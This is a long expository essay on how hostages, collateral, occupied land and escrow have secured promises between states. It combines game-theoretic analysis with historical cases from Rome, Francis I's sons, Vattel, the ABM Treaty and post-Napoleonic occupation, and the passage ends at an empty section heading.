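# Hostages, collateral and escrow as security for promises between states

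## How a pledge makes a promise believable

A pledge is something of value that one party puts at risk so that another will believe its promise. Rulers and governments have pledged their sons, provinces, gold, uranium and money in foreign banks, and may one day pledge the chips and software behind artificial intelligence. The practice is ancient, but most of the theory is recent and comes from economists and sociologists who were thinking about house sales, supply contracts and jobs rather than treaties. They asked when a pledge binds the party that gives it, and when it merely gives something valuable to someone who will find a reason to keep it. That question applies well enough to promises between states.

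### The commitment problem

Suppose that state A keeps an army in a mountain pass on its border with state B. The army is expensive, and its presence stops trade that both states want. B offers to leave the pass empty if A withdraws, which would make both better off. But A keeps its army there because it knows that once the army has gone, B could occupy the pass overnight and control the border from then on.

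In this example, which uses invented numbers, the present position is worth zero to both states. If A withdraws and B keeps its promise, A gains 5 and B gains 4. If B instead seizes the pass after the withdrawal, B gains 16 and A loses 10. Once A has left, B therefore gains 12 more by breaking its word than by keeping it.

This is a commitment problem. A does not believe B's promise because B will gain by breaking it later and no higher authority can compel B to keep it. B's government may sincerely intend to keep the promise when it signs, but still be tempted to break it a year later, or be replaced by a government that did not make it.

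Private firms have a milder form of the difficulty, since courts can enforce their contracts. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argues that lawyers and economists assumed courts enforce promises knowledgeably and at low cost, and so neglected the other devices businesses use to make their promises good. That assumption fails between sovereign states. A tribunal may rule against B, but it cannot force B out of the pass. Williamson also cites the economist Lester Telser, who calls an agreement self-enforcing if the injured party's only recourse after a violation is to end the agreement. That would be no remedy for A, which would already have lost the pass.

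Reputation often helps. States deal with one another repeatedly and other states are watching, so a government that cheats may later find no partners. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on the subject, the sociologist Raub (2009) treats repeated dealings and the spread of news as the two things that ordinarily sustain cooperation between selfish parties. He says they fail in one-off encounters and when one party gets a "golden opportunity", a single chance to cheat so attractive that no later punishment outweighs it. The pass offers B that kind of chance, and seizing it would also weaken A's power to punish B afterwards.

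B needs a way to change its own future incentives, visibly and permanently. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, since the seller can guess that he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price, plus the lost $5,000, would now exceed what the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

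Schelling's buyer binds himself to put pressure on the other side. Binding oneself can also support a promise that benefits both sides, as in an example Raub borrows from Schelling's later book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A kidnapper has lost his nerve, and both he and his prisoner want the prisoner to go free, but the kidnapper fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure him by confessing to something shameful, or by doing something shameful in front of him. The kidnapper could then reveal the secret if the prisoner talked.

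Schelling himself points out a weakness in the house buyer's scheme. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, adding that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A rational third party would take the money. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that buying them all off costs too much, or dealing with an institution whose whole business depends on never renegotiating. Treaties have the same problem. If B would owe its forfeit to an outsider, B and the outsider have an incentive to settle privately at A's expense.

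### Pledge, hostage, collateral and escrow

A pledge is anything of value put at risk to secure a promise. The giver puts it up, and the holder has custody of it. More specific terms, such as hostage, collateral and escrow, differ in who has custody and in what happens to the pledge after a breach.

A hostage is a person whom the giver hands over to the other side, or leaves where the other side can harm them. After a breach, the holder may imprison or kill the hostage, which hurts the giver but brings the holder little material benefit. Economists also use the word for things. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, compare hostages to drinking wine from the same glass. The host who shares the glass hands nothing over, but risks his own life if the wine is poisoned.

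Collateral is an asset that the other party may keep or sell if the giver breaks the promise. It leaves the victim with something useful, as when a bank takes the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. In escrow, a third party holds the pledge and returns it or gives it up under rules fixed in advance. The trigger is the event or finding that activates those rules. Forfeiture means that the giver loses the pledge after a breach, whether it passes to somebody else or the holder destroys it.

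A pledge differs from direct coercion, in which the injured state receives nothing beforehand and answers a breach with force, sabotage or new penalties. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) draws a similar line between credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, and credible commitments, which support alliances and exchange. Williamson thinks the study of commitments is more fundamental, though threats have received far more attention. If A already holds B's gold when B moves into the pass, A can punish the breach without starting a war. Otherwise, A must first decide whether the pass is worth fighting for, and B will already have guessed what A will decide.

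### The trust game

Game theorists would call the mountain pass example a Trust Game. One player, the trustor, decides whether to place trust. If she does, the other player, the trustee, decides whether to honour or abuse it. Raub uses this game to explain pledges, summarising two decades of work with Jeroen Weesie, Gideon Keren and others.

Reasoning backwards from the last move solves the game. If A withdraws, B gets 4 for keeping its promise and 16 for breaking it, so B breaks it. A foresees this and stays put, because withdrawing would give it −10 and staying gives it zero. These choices form the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player does the best it can at every point where it might have to act, so that neither relies on an empty threat or promise. Both states get zero, although A would have got 5 and B 4 if A had withdrawn and B had kept its promise.

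Now suppose that B can first put up a pledge, which it loses if and only if A withdraws and B then seizes the pass. If the pledge is worth H to B, seizing the pass now brings B 16 − H, against 4 for restraint, so B will keep its promise if H is greater than 12. A can work this out too, and withdraws. B foresees the withdrawal and offers the pledge voluntarily, because it ends up with 4 instead of nothing. The pledge need not be worth anything to A, and B gets it back untouched if it keeps its promise.

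Raub lists several faults in this simple model. The most telling is that B should be willing to pledge any amount, even its entire treasury, because it never expects to lose the pledge. People do not behave like that. For instance, contracts that make employees repay training costs if they quit early usually cover only part of those costs. In Raub's fuller model, therefore, bad luck can cause a bad outcome even when the trustee behaves well, setting up the pledge is costly, and the trustor is unsure what sort of trustee she is facing. A pledge can then serve three purposes.

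It binds the giver by removing the gain from cheating, as in the simple game.

A pledge can also compensate the victim, provided that the victim receives it when it is forfeited and that it is worth something to the victim. In the fuller model, this matters most when bad luck is likely. A trustor who runs a large risk of loss through nobody's fault wants to be paid if things go badly, even if she knows that the trustee has no wish to cheat her.

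The last function of a pledge is to signal what the giver intends. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. If he expects a better offer from another city, the house will weaken his bargaining position when the offer comes. If he plans to stay, he loses nothing by buying it. The employer can therefore learn something from the purchase that she could not observe directly. In the model, this works only if putting up the pledge is a greater burden for the dishonest type than for the honest type, whatever happens afterwards. A large pledge that is equally easy for both to put up reveals nothing, even though it may bind both. In the case of the pass, a government that plans a war next spring will need its gold then. One that plans no war can leave the gold abroad more easily, and its readiness to do so is some evidence about its plans.

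In the simple game, it makes no difference whether the victim receives the forfeited pledge or the holder destroys it. The choice matters a good deal once compensation matters, and also because of a problem that Schelling raises about threats in general. Once a threat has failed, a state has no reason to carry it out if doing so would be harmful to itself or merely pointless. Threats to destroy a pledge often have this problem. When B is already in the pass, A gains nothing by killing a hostage or sinking a ship, and B may expect A to lose heart, whereas A needs no such resolve to take possession of B's gold.

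### What the holder wants

That seems to favour pledges the holder would want. Williamson's model at first leads to the same conclusion, and putting some illustrative figures into the formulas from his 1985 book shows why. A buyer orders a part. To make it, the supplier must first spend 12 on equipment that has no other use, and then 20 on production. The buyer does not yet know what the part will be worth when delivery is due, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the value turns out to be low, he can cancel.

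With no pledge, the supplier has to recover the cost of idle equipment from the orders that go through, and breaks even at a price of 40. The buyer then cancels whenever the part is worth less than 40 to him, although it is worth making whenever he values it above 20. If the buyer instead pledges 12, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the supplier breaks even at a price of 32. The buyer then takes delivery whenever the part is worth more than 20 to him, since cancelling would cost him 12. His average gain rises from 18 to 20.

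If the buyer's pledge of 12 is destroyed after a cancellation, the supplier gets no compensation and must charge about 36. The buyer's average gain then falls to about 17, which is less than he had with no pledge. So in Williamson's basic model, the best pledge is one that the holder values in full, and money would be ideal.

Williamson then explains why money may be a poor choice of pledge. A holder who wants the pledge has a reason to cause a breach that lets it keep the pledge. A supplier holding the buyer's money can withhold information the buyer needs, or follow the letter of the contract so grudgingly that the buyer gives up, and a court will find it hard to prove intent. The supplier may also claim to have bought equipment for 12 when it has spent only 5, and then keep the 12 on a technicality. Since no contract foresees everything, even an honest supplier can haggle over the gaps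 while holding the buyer's money. This is the holder's opportunism, the danger that the holder keeps or exploits the pledge even though the giver kept the promise. Williamson's illustration is a king who loves two daughters equally and has to post one of them as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and the holder has less reason to want to keep her.

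Williamson's argument is often summarized as saying that a good pledge is worth much to the giver and little to the holder. He limits this advice to pledges used only to screen good partners from bad ones. The advice is sound when the danger is a grasping holder, but it is poor when the holder needs compensation for real losses, because a pledge the holder does not want will not cover them.

Treaties seem closer to the king's case than to the supplier's. In the supply contract, cancellation is ordinary and involves no bad faith, and with these figures one order in five is cancelled even under the best arrangement. If the pledge is useless to the holder, each cancellation wastes it. The parties to a peace treaty hope that the pledge will never be forfeited, so the expected waste is smaller. But the holder is more tempted to keep the pledge, because no court will make it give the pledge back.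 An invaded state would no doubt like compensation too, but few pledges could compensate it for a lost border.

Some pledges are safe from the holder's opportunism because only the giver can use them. Williamson notes that a buyer who invests in equipment suited only to one supplier's product gives that supplier a kind of assurance without handing anything over. The employee's house near the office is a similar pledge, since the employer cannot confiscate it and would not want it. But Raub warns that an employee who has moved house can no longer leave easily if the employer breaks her own promises. When both parties can cheat, he says, the obvious remedy is for both to put up pledges.

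### Experiments

Raub and Keren (1993) built a game-theoretic model of the pledge and tested its predictions in several experiments. The results supported both subgame perfect equilibrium, under which players offer and accept pledges when the incentives favor it, and the maximin rule, under which a player chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), reports further experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players, not just one, gain by cheating.

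The finding most relevant to treaties comes from Raub's later review, which covers the 1993 study and experiments by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens. Trust and cooperation depended strongly on whether the victim would receive something from the forfeited pledge. In the simple model this should not matter, because if a pledge is big enough to stop the trustee from cheating, it will never be forfeited. The maximin rule may be part of the explanation, since a cautious trustor looks first at what she will have left if the worst happens. Raub also mentions that people may take the offer of a pledge as a kindness and respond in kind, in which case even a small pledge might encourage cooperation.

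The participants were individuals playing games, so the results do not show how large a pledge a government would need. They do support the basic mechanism, but they also suggest that the other side will be less willing than the theory implies to accept a pledge that is useless to it.

### Three conditions

In the simple game, B loses its pledge if and only if it breaks its promise. Between states, this is not certain. A may fail to notice a breach, or notice it and do nothing. B may also keep its promise and still lose the pledge through an accident, a false report or a dishonest holder. A more realistic account therefore needs a few more quantities.

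| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | what the giver gains by breaking the promise |
| H | what the pledge is worth to the giver |
| p | the chance that the giver loses the pledge after a breach |
| q | the chance that the giver loses the pledge without a breach |
| S | what the giver gains from the agreement if it keeps the promise |
| K | what the pledge is worth to the holder |
| R | what the holder loses by keeping the pledge wrongly |

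Deterrence comes first. A giver that breaks the promise gains G and loses the pledge with probability p, an expected loss of pH. A giver that keeps the promise still faces an expected loss of qH. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if the difference between the two losses covers the gain:

(p − q)H ≥ G

With a perfect trigger, p is 1 and q is 0, so the condition becomes H ≥ G, as in the simple game. In the pass, 12 points are at stake. If the chance of forfeiture after a breach is 80 per cent and the chance of wrongful forfeiture is 5 per cent, B's pledge must satisfy 0.75H ≥ 12, so H must be at least 16. If B thinks it would have only a 40 per cent chance of losing the pledge after a breach, H must be at least about 34.

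H is what the pledge is worth to the giver when the giver is tempted to break the promise, and the holder can only guess at it. In a Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir let the gods tie him up after the god Tyr put a hand in his jaws as security for their promise to release him. The gods did not release him, and Fenrir bit off the hand. He had overestimated how much the gods valued the hand compared with keeping him bound.

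Participation is the giver's side of the bargain. A government will not put up a pledge if it expects to lose more by wrongful forfeiture than it gains from the agreement:

S ≥ qH

With H at 16 and q at 0.05, S must be at least 0.8. B gains 4 more from the deal than from passing, so it would accept any pledge worth up to 80. The simple game had no such limit. Raub finds the same in his fuller model, where the pledge has an upper limit only if the giver can lose it without cheating. He adds that the costs of setting up and running the arrangement must also stay below the giver's gain.

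Deterrence sets a floor on the size of the pledge and participation sets a ceiling, and an unreliable trigger brings the two closer together. In the example of the pass, raising q from 5 to 20 per cent lifts the floor from 16 to 20, because an honest giver now has less of an advantage over a cheat, and lowers the ceiling from 80 to 20. If q rises any further, no pledge will work, because one large enough to deter B is too risky for B to offer. In general, a workable pledge exists only if q/p is no greater than S/(S + G). A larger pledge therefore cannot make up for an unreliable judge, and when the temptation is large compared with the benefits of the deal, the judge has to be very reliable.

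The third condition concerns the holder, who returns the pledge only if keeping it wrongly would cost at least as much as the pledge is worth:

K ≤ R

R may include the loss of the agreement itself, retaliation by the giver, and distrust from every other state that might later leave something in the holder's care. An unsigned study note on Williamson's article rejects his whole argument on the ground that the holder will return the hostages or execute them, whichever suits it, whatever anyone agreed beforehand. That is correct about the holder, but a pledge can still work if the parties arrange matters so that returning it suits the holder. They can lower K by sending the ugly daughter, or raise R by choosing a custodian that depends on its reputation, such as the institutions Schelling imagined.

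A failure here also undoes deterrence. If B is convinced that A will keep the gold whatever B does, then q is close to 1, and the difference between p and q disappears or turns negative. Behaving well no longer protects the gold, so B may as well take the pass.

### Five questions

These conditions include quantities that nobody can measure in a real negotiation, but they still show what to examine. Anyone judging a pledge, whether it secures a Roman treaty or a contract written in computer code, needs answers to five questions.

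1. What does the giver put at risk? The thing must hurt to lose, and go on hurting until the temptation has passed. If the holder can also use it, the victim has some hope of compensation and the giver has more to fear.
2. Who holds it? The other party, a neutral custodian and the giver itself have different reasons to keep the pledge, to return it or to look away.
3. Who decides that the giver broke the promise? Both p and q depend on this judge's eyesight and honesty. If the judge is also the holder, it can award itself the pledge.
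4. What happens then? The pledge may pass to the victim, go to somebody else or be destroyed. It may also stay where it is because nobody has the nerve to act, and a giver who expects that has little to fear from a breach.
5. When does the giver get the pledge back? If A returns B's gold on the day that its army leaves the pass, the gold has secured nothing. If the treaty sets no date at all, A can always find one more reason to wait.

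## People given as hostages in treaties

For more than two thousand years, rulers in Europe and around the Mediterranean used hostages to secure treaties. The hostages were mostly the sons of kings and nobles, and their situation had little in common with a modern kidnapping. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, stresses that medieval rulers received hostages under agreements instead of seizing them. Olsson, in *Hostages of the Northmen*, a study of Scandinavian practice, adopts Kosto's definition, under which a hostage loses his liberty to guarantee someone else's promise. Much of the trouble with hostages arose because a king could break his word and remain at home while the other side held his son.

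### Rome

After losing the Second Punic War, Carthage agreed in 201 BC to pay Rome 10,000 talents of silver in fifty yearly instalments and to give a hundred hostages. The Roman general Scipio would choose them, according to *The Interview Between Hannibal And Scipio In Africa*, a narrative drawn from the ancient historians Polybius and Livy. Polybius adds that they had to be between fourteen and thirty years old.

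Rome made similar demands of Antiochus III, the Seleucid king of Syria, in the peace of 188 BC. Appian, in *The Syrian Wars*, reports that the king had to pay 15,000 talents, most of it over twelve years, and give twenty hostages chosen by the consul. Polybius puts their ages at eighteen to forty-five. The king had to replace the hostages every three years (Thijs 2016, *Hostages of Rome*), except his son Antiochus, who had to stay.

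These terms kept the hostages valuable as security. If the king had picked them, he could have sent men he would not miss. Bennett and Weikert (2016) report in *The State of Play*, a survey of research on medieval hostages, that King John of England suspected his barons of doing this fourteen centuries later. Replacing the hostages every three years also helped, since a courtier who mattered in 188 BC might be out of favour by 180 BC.

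Rome treated most of its treaty hostages as guests. Walker's *The Termination of Hostageship*, part of a study of hostages in Republican Rome, describes young Carthaginians living in Latin towns with large households of slaves. When some were unhappy in Norba, envoys from Carthage asked the Senate to move them, and it agreed. The state built a house in Rome for the Syrian prince Antiochus. But this comfort depended on Rome's goodwill. In 198 BC, a magistrate confined the hostages indoors after a slave rising near their quarters.

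Getting hostages back could be difficult even after a debt was paid. Antiochus eventually went home from Rome, and his nephew Demetrius replaced him as a hostage. The Seleucids paid the last of their indemnity in 173 BC, but eleven years later Rome still held Demetrius. He asked the Senate to release him, and it refused. By then a child sat on the Syrian throne, and Polybius, who knew Demetrius well, thought the senators preferred a weak king to a capable one. Demetrius escaped by ship with Polybius's help and took the throne.

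The hostages Carthage gave Rome in 149 BC secured its obedience while it disarmed, but Carthage had no security for Rome's promise, and Rome took advantage. Carthage had surrendered with a Roman army on its way, and the Senate promised the Carthaginians their freedom and territory if they gave 300 hostages and obeyed the consuls. Walker mentions that Polybius assumed the war was over when he heard that Carthage had agreed. The consuls took the hostages, demanded the city's weapons, and then told the inhabitants to leave and settle ten miles from the sea. They refused, and Rome destroyed the city three years later.

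The Greeks sometimes avoided this danger by lodging hostages with a third party. Walker counts six cases in which Greek states did this and none in which Rome did. In 173 BC, for example, creditors and debtors in the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece, ended a violent quarrel by both sending hostages to Corinth. Walker argues that neutral custody suited parties of roughly equal strength, since neither would let the other dominate. Rome usually dealt with states it had beaten and had no reason to share control.

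A third state might capture the hostages and use them to win allies. The Carthaginians held hostages from the tribes of Spain in their fortress at Cartagena to secure the tribes' loyalty. When Scipio took Cartagena in 209 BC, he sent the hostages home in return for their tribes' support for Rome.

### Francis I and his sons

The Treaty of Madrid is the clearest case of a king giving hostages and then breaking his promise. In February 1525 Emperor Charles V's army captured Francis I of France at Pavia in northern Italy. Charles wanted the duchy of Burgundy, which the French crown had taken from his family half a century earlier. Francis argued that he could persuade his subjects to give it up only if he were free, so Charles would have to release him first and trust him to deliver Burgundy afterwards.

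On 14 January 1526 Francis signed the treaty, promising to cede Burgundy, abandon his claims in Italy and return to prison if he did not carry out the terms. The day before, he had secretly declared in front of witnesses that he was acting under duress and that his concessions would be void. Charles's chancellor, Mercurino Gattinara, expected Francis to cheat and refused to seal the treaty.

Charles let the French send either the king's two eldest sons as security, or the eldest son and twelve leading nobles and soldiers. The king's mother, Louise of Savoy, who was governing France in his absence, chose to send the two boys. France kept the commanders it would need if the war began again, so this pledge would hamper it less after a breach than the other would have.

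The exchange took place on 17 March in the middle of the Bidasoa, the border river. Francis crossed to France, while the dauphin François, aged eight, and his brother Henri, aged six, crossed to Spain. Once home, Francis put off ratifying the treaty. Representatives of Burgundy declared that the duchy would not leave the kingdom, and in May Francis joined the pope, Venice and other Italian states in a league against Charles. Francis offered money for his sons instead of the duchy.

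Nobody doubted that Francis had broken the treaty, but Charles had difficulty responding. If he killed the children, he would disgrace himself and lose his only bargaining leverage. Francis also had a third son at home, so the succession did not depend on the two in Spain. Charles instead made their captivity harsher by taking away their French attendants and moving them between castles. A French official who visited in 1529 found them in a bare, dark room and reported that the dauphin had trouble understanding French.

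Louise and Margaret of Austria, Charles's aunt, negotiated the Peace of Cambrai in August 1529. Francis kept Burgundy but gave up his Italian claims and agreed to pay two million gold crowns for the boys, 1.2 million of it in coin before their release. Testing and counting the coins took months, so the princes did not cross the Bidasoa until 1 July 1530.

The hostages therefore failed to bind Francis, who gained more from keeping Burgundy than he expected to lose by leaving his sons in Spain. But they did compensate Charles, who returned them for a very large sum even though he never managed to enforce the promise.

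Francis's predecessor John II had behaved differently in a similar position. The English captured John at Poitiers in 1356, and the Treaty of Brétigny (1360) set his ransom at three million gold crowns. He went home after paying the first part and left dozens of nobles and townsmen as hostages, including two of his sons. In 1363 one of the sons, Louis of Anjou, broke his parole by not returning to custody. John sailed back to England, surrendered himself and died in London in April 1364. Chroniclers admired his sense of honour, though he may also have hoped to negotiate better terms in person. France never paid the whole ransom, and war began again in 1369.

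John and Francis both left sons behind as hostages, so the hostages alone cannot explain why John came back and Francis did not. John seems to have cared more about keeping his word, but the treaties also required different things. John's ransom could be paid in instalments, and each payment gave the other side some reason to continue with the agreement. Burgundy was a single large concession, and once Francis refused to hand it over, Charles could not easily recover it without a war.

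### When the holder would not kill

A medieval hostage could be killed if the promise was broken, at least in principle. In 1152 King Stephen of England was besieging Newbury Castle, which a minor baron, John Marshal, held for Stephen's rival Matilda. As Friedman tells the story in *The Hostage Problem*, John offered to surrender if no relief came within three days and gave his young son William as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in men and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who later became regent of England.

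The exact words are doubtful, because the story comes from a biography in praise of William. *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (Beach Combing, 2012), a blog post, also notes that people told almost the same tale about the Italian countess Caterina Sforza. But the story shows why such threats failed. Friedman observes that Stephen overestimated William's worth to his father, and that once John had cheated, killing William would have gained Stephen nothing. A king with a reputation for killing children might have had less trouble with John, but Stephen had no such reputation and could not acquire one in time.

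Stephen's restraint was normal. Kosto finds that breaches of hostage agreements were common and executions rare. According to Beach Combing, Kosto found only about thirty medieval cases in which holders killed their hostages. Olsson says that Kosto examined 325 cases of hostage-giving from the years 500 to 1000 alone. These figures do not show how likely a hostage was to be killed after a breach, because they do not include the number of breaches. Walker warns that ancient historians described unusual events more often than ordinary ones, and medieval chroniclers surely did the same. They had little to write about when both sides kept a treaty, so breaches may look more common than they were. Killings were the kind of event they recorded, so Kosto's finding that executions were rare is more reliable than his finding that breaches were common.

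Holders had practical reasons, as well as pity, to spare their hostages. In 212 BC hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, escaped from Rome. The Romans caught and executed them. Livy says that the punishment enraged both cities, and conspirators in Tarentum soon opened the gates to Hannibal. By killing the hostages, Rome had lost its security, because the families could no longer protect them by staying loyal.

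Some holders did carry out their threats. When Diarmait, king of Leinster in Ireland, rebelled against Ruaidrí of Connacht, he received a warning that his son could lose his head. After Diarmait rebelled again, Beach Combing relates, Ruaidrí sent him the head. Other holders punished hostages without killing them. The Danish prince Cnut, whom the English drove out in 1014, mutilated the hostages they had given his father and put them ashore. Bennett and Weikert report the historian Alice Hicklin's view that this was calculated, since the survivors' faces would remind everyone of the penalty for breaking an oath.

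More often the holder kept the hostage. This was a real penalty, as the case of the French princes shows, but it fell mostly on the hostage. The ruler who had broken the promise suffered only to the extent that he missed or needed the hostage.

### Why the practice lasted

Rome went on collecting hostages for centuries, even though they often failed to keep the peace and the sources seldom mention any severe punishment when the states that gave them broke their agreements. Thijs concludes from this that hostages must have served other purposes as well.

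One was to prove good faith, which the Romans called *fides*. Cotys, a king in Thrace, had fought for Macedon against Rome and had given the Macedonian king his son as a hostage. After Macedon's defeat, he told the Senate that the demand for hostages had forced him into the alliance. The senators answered that the hostages proved he had joined willingly, so they were treating hostages as a sign of the giver's intentions. But this can hardly explain the practice as a whole. Thijs also finds that Rome received by far the most hostages from communities that had formally surrendered, and a defeated city that could not refuse revealed little about its intentions by complying. Francis did not show good faith by giving up his sons either, because he had already disowned the treaty.

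Other historians suggest that Rome meant to educate future allies. Antiochus, the prince with the house in Rome, later became king and never openly opposed Roman policy. Thijs accepts that hostages could acquire Roman sympathies, but he doubts that Rome planned this. If Rome had wanted friendly kings, he argues, it would have asked for first-born sons, who were due to inherit, and would not have made Demetrius escape to claim his throne.

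Hostages also brought glory to the holder. Roman generals led them in triumphal processions and boasted of them on their tombs. Bennett and Weikert describe medieval kings doing much the same. King John, who had received two Scottish princesses under a treaty of 1209, showed off his Scottish hostages at a feast in 1213. The evidence for this motive is good. The motive explains why a victor might want hostages even if he expected the treaty to fail, but not why two equal parties would exchange them.

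Mutual exchanges of hostages were far more common than one-sided giving in the medieval cases that Olsson discusses. They usually secured an envoy's safe passage or a truce of limited length, after which both sides sent the hostages home. Thijs likewise thinks that parleys and truces were the most natural occasions for giving hostages. Breaking such a promise seldom gained much, so even a weak threat to the hostages might be enough to prevent it. A father who saw one chance in ten of losing his son might take that risk to win a duchy, but hardly to rob an envoy. The practice probably lasted in part because it worked for these small, short promises, most of which left no story behind. The sources cannot prove this, but it fits both the frequent failure of major treaties and the continued demand for hostages.

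### Vattel and the modern bans

The last well-known hostages of this kind in Europe were two British peers, the Earl of Sussex and Lord Cathcart, who went to France in 1748. The Peace of Aix-la-Chapelle required Britain to give back Cape Breton, an island off Canada with the fortress of Louisbourg, and news of the handover would take months to cross the Atlantic. Many people in Britain thought the arrangement humiliating, but it had a definite end. The peers could leave once France had reliable news that Britain had returned the island and its other overseas conquests, and they went home in 1749.

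Ten years after that peace, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel described in *The Law of Nations* what could serve as security for a treaty. He used "pledge" only for movable goods, a narrower meaning than economists give it.

| Vattel's term | What stands behind the promise | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Another state's promise of help | The guarantor helps the injured party to obtain performance |
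| Surety | Another state's promise to stand in for the giver | The surety performs or pays in the giver's place |
| Pledge | Jewels or other movable goods | The holder may keep them |
| Mortgage | Towns or provinces | The holder may keep them |
| Hostage | A person's liberty | The holder may go on detaining the person |

Vattel insisted that a hostage risks only his liberty, because a sovereign has no right to dispose of an innocent subject's life and so cannot give that right to another sovereign. He also required the holder to release hostages as soon as the giver had kept the promise they secured, and not to keep them over another grievance. These humane rules described what most holders had long done, but they left the holder with a weaker threat. A peer living comfortably in Paris could serve as security during a delay of some months, but it is hard to imagine him restraining a government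 determined to keep a province.

Armies went on seizing civilians to keep occupied towns quiet, and in the Second World War German commanders shot hostages in large numbers. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German generals for such killings in the Balkans, but it accepted that an occupying army could lawfully execute hostages as a last resort. The following year, Article 34 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibited the taking of hostages without exception.

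The International Convention against the Taking of Hostages, which the United Nations adopted in 1979, extended the ban beyond war. It covers anyone who seizes or detains a person and threatens, in the words Bennett and Weikert quote, "to kill, to injure, or to continue to detain" that person in order to compel a state or some other third party to act. Governments that join must prosecute offenders or extradite them. Because the definition includes threats of continued detention, it covers even the mild form of hostage-holding that Vattel allowed. Charles V would be breaking the convention today if he kept the French princes until their father gave up Burgundy, even if he treated them well.

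### Whole populations as hostages

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, even after suffering a first attack. Schelling compared this balance of terror to the ancient exchange of hostages on an enormous scale. Neither side had to hand anyone over, because each side's missiles could reach the other's people at home within half an hour.

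In this view, a state that learned to shoot down missiles would take back its own hostages while keeping the enemy's. Even a defence that failed against a full attack might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. Strategists therefore worried that defences would tempt their owner to attack, or frighten the other side into attacking before the defences were ready.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory against ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to a hundred interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Many commentators have read the treaty as a promise by each government to leave its own population exposed to attack.

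The text of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty does not mention hostages, and the two sides had simpler reasons to sign it. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, a few months after completing it, which suggests that it had not given up much by signing. The idea that each side had left its people undefended as hostages became more persuasive in 1983, when President Reagan proposed a shield in space so that Americans would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. The United States then wanted to defend its people, and the treaty was an obstacle.

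The exposed populations secured the promise not to attack. The promise not to build defences had much weaker security, because the injured side could only complain, or leave the treaty and build defences of its own. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated the treaty. The United States protested for years, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Nobody proposed attacking a Soviet city in response. Either party could also withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

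The superpowers' promise not to attack each other with nuclear weapons had King Stephen's problem in a far worse form, because retaliation would save nobody once the missiles had fallen. Governments tried to make the threat of retaliation believable by hiding missiles in submarines and preparing orders in advance. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but historians cannot tell how often either would have started one without the threat.

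J. Kenneth Smail, an anthropologist at Kenyon College in Ohio, proposed reviving the use of hostages. From 1982 he published a series of papers suggesting that the superpowers exchange citizens, and by 1988 he was describing these hostages as volunteers. He called them "emissaries of trust" and hoped to combine deterrence with building confidence. He restated the idea in *The Giving of Hostages* (2016).

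An exchange of this kind has an advantage over the older practice because the holder does not have to be willing to harm the hostages. If thousands of Americans lived in Soviet cities, an American attack on those cities would kill them without any decision by the Soviet government. A sudden recall of the hostages would also give warning of an attack.

Neither superpower tried the idea, and the hostages might have added little security. A government prepared to risk millions of its people in a nuclear war might not hesitate over a few thousand more. The exchange would have to include people whom the leaders could not bear to lose, such as their own children, and each side would have reason to suspect, as King John did, that any hostage offered was of little value.

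Smail's volunteers offer an answer to the main moral objection to nuclear deterrence, which is that it threatens innocent people to control somebody else. The American theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Drivers would take more care, but nobody would think this justified using the babies. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the babies would suffer at once, whereas people living under nuclear deterrence lead ordinary lives and can almost forget that they are hostages. He still thought the threat wrong, and defended it only as a necessity while no safer protection existed.

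Volunteers would have agreed to the risk, which the inhabitants of Moscow and Chicago never did. But in a crisis they might want to leave. If the hosts let them go, the pledge would disappear when it mattered most. If the hosts kept them to restrain the other government, that would be hostage-taking under the 1979 convention.

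## Land occupied until a treaty is carried out

Vattel listed towns and provinces among the securities for a treaty, and a victorious army usually occupies some already when peace talks begin. Land cannot escape, as the hostage Demetrius did when he left Rome by ship. An occupier can also respond to a breach by staying, whereas someone holding a hostage must be willing to harm him, which King Stephen was not.

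The allies who defeated Napoleon occupied part of France in 1815 as security for the peace treaty. According to The Key Reporter's *Our Friends the Enemies*, they stationed 150,000 troops in the north and north-east for an occupation that was to last up to five years, and France had to pay an indemnity of 700 million francs. The troops left after three years. Germany made a similar arrangement with France in 1871 and received all its money early. The Allies did the same to Germany after the First World War. They left in 1930 and did not stop German troops from entering the returned land six years later.

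### Germany in France, 1871 to 1873

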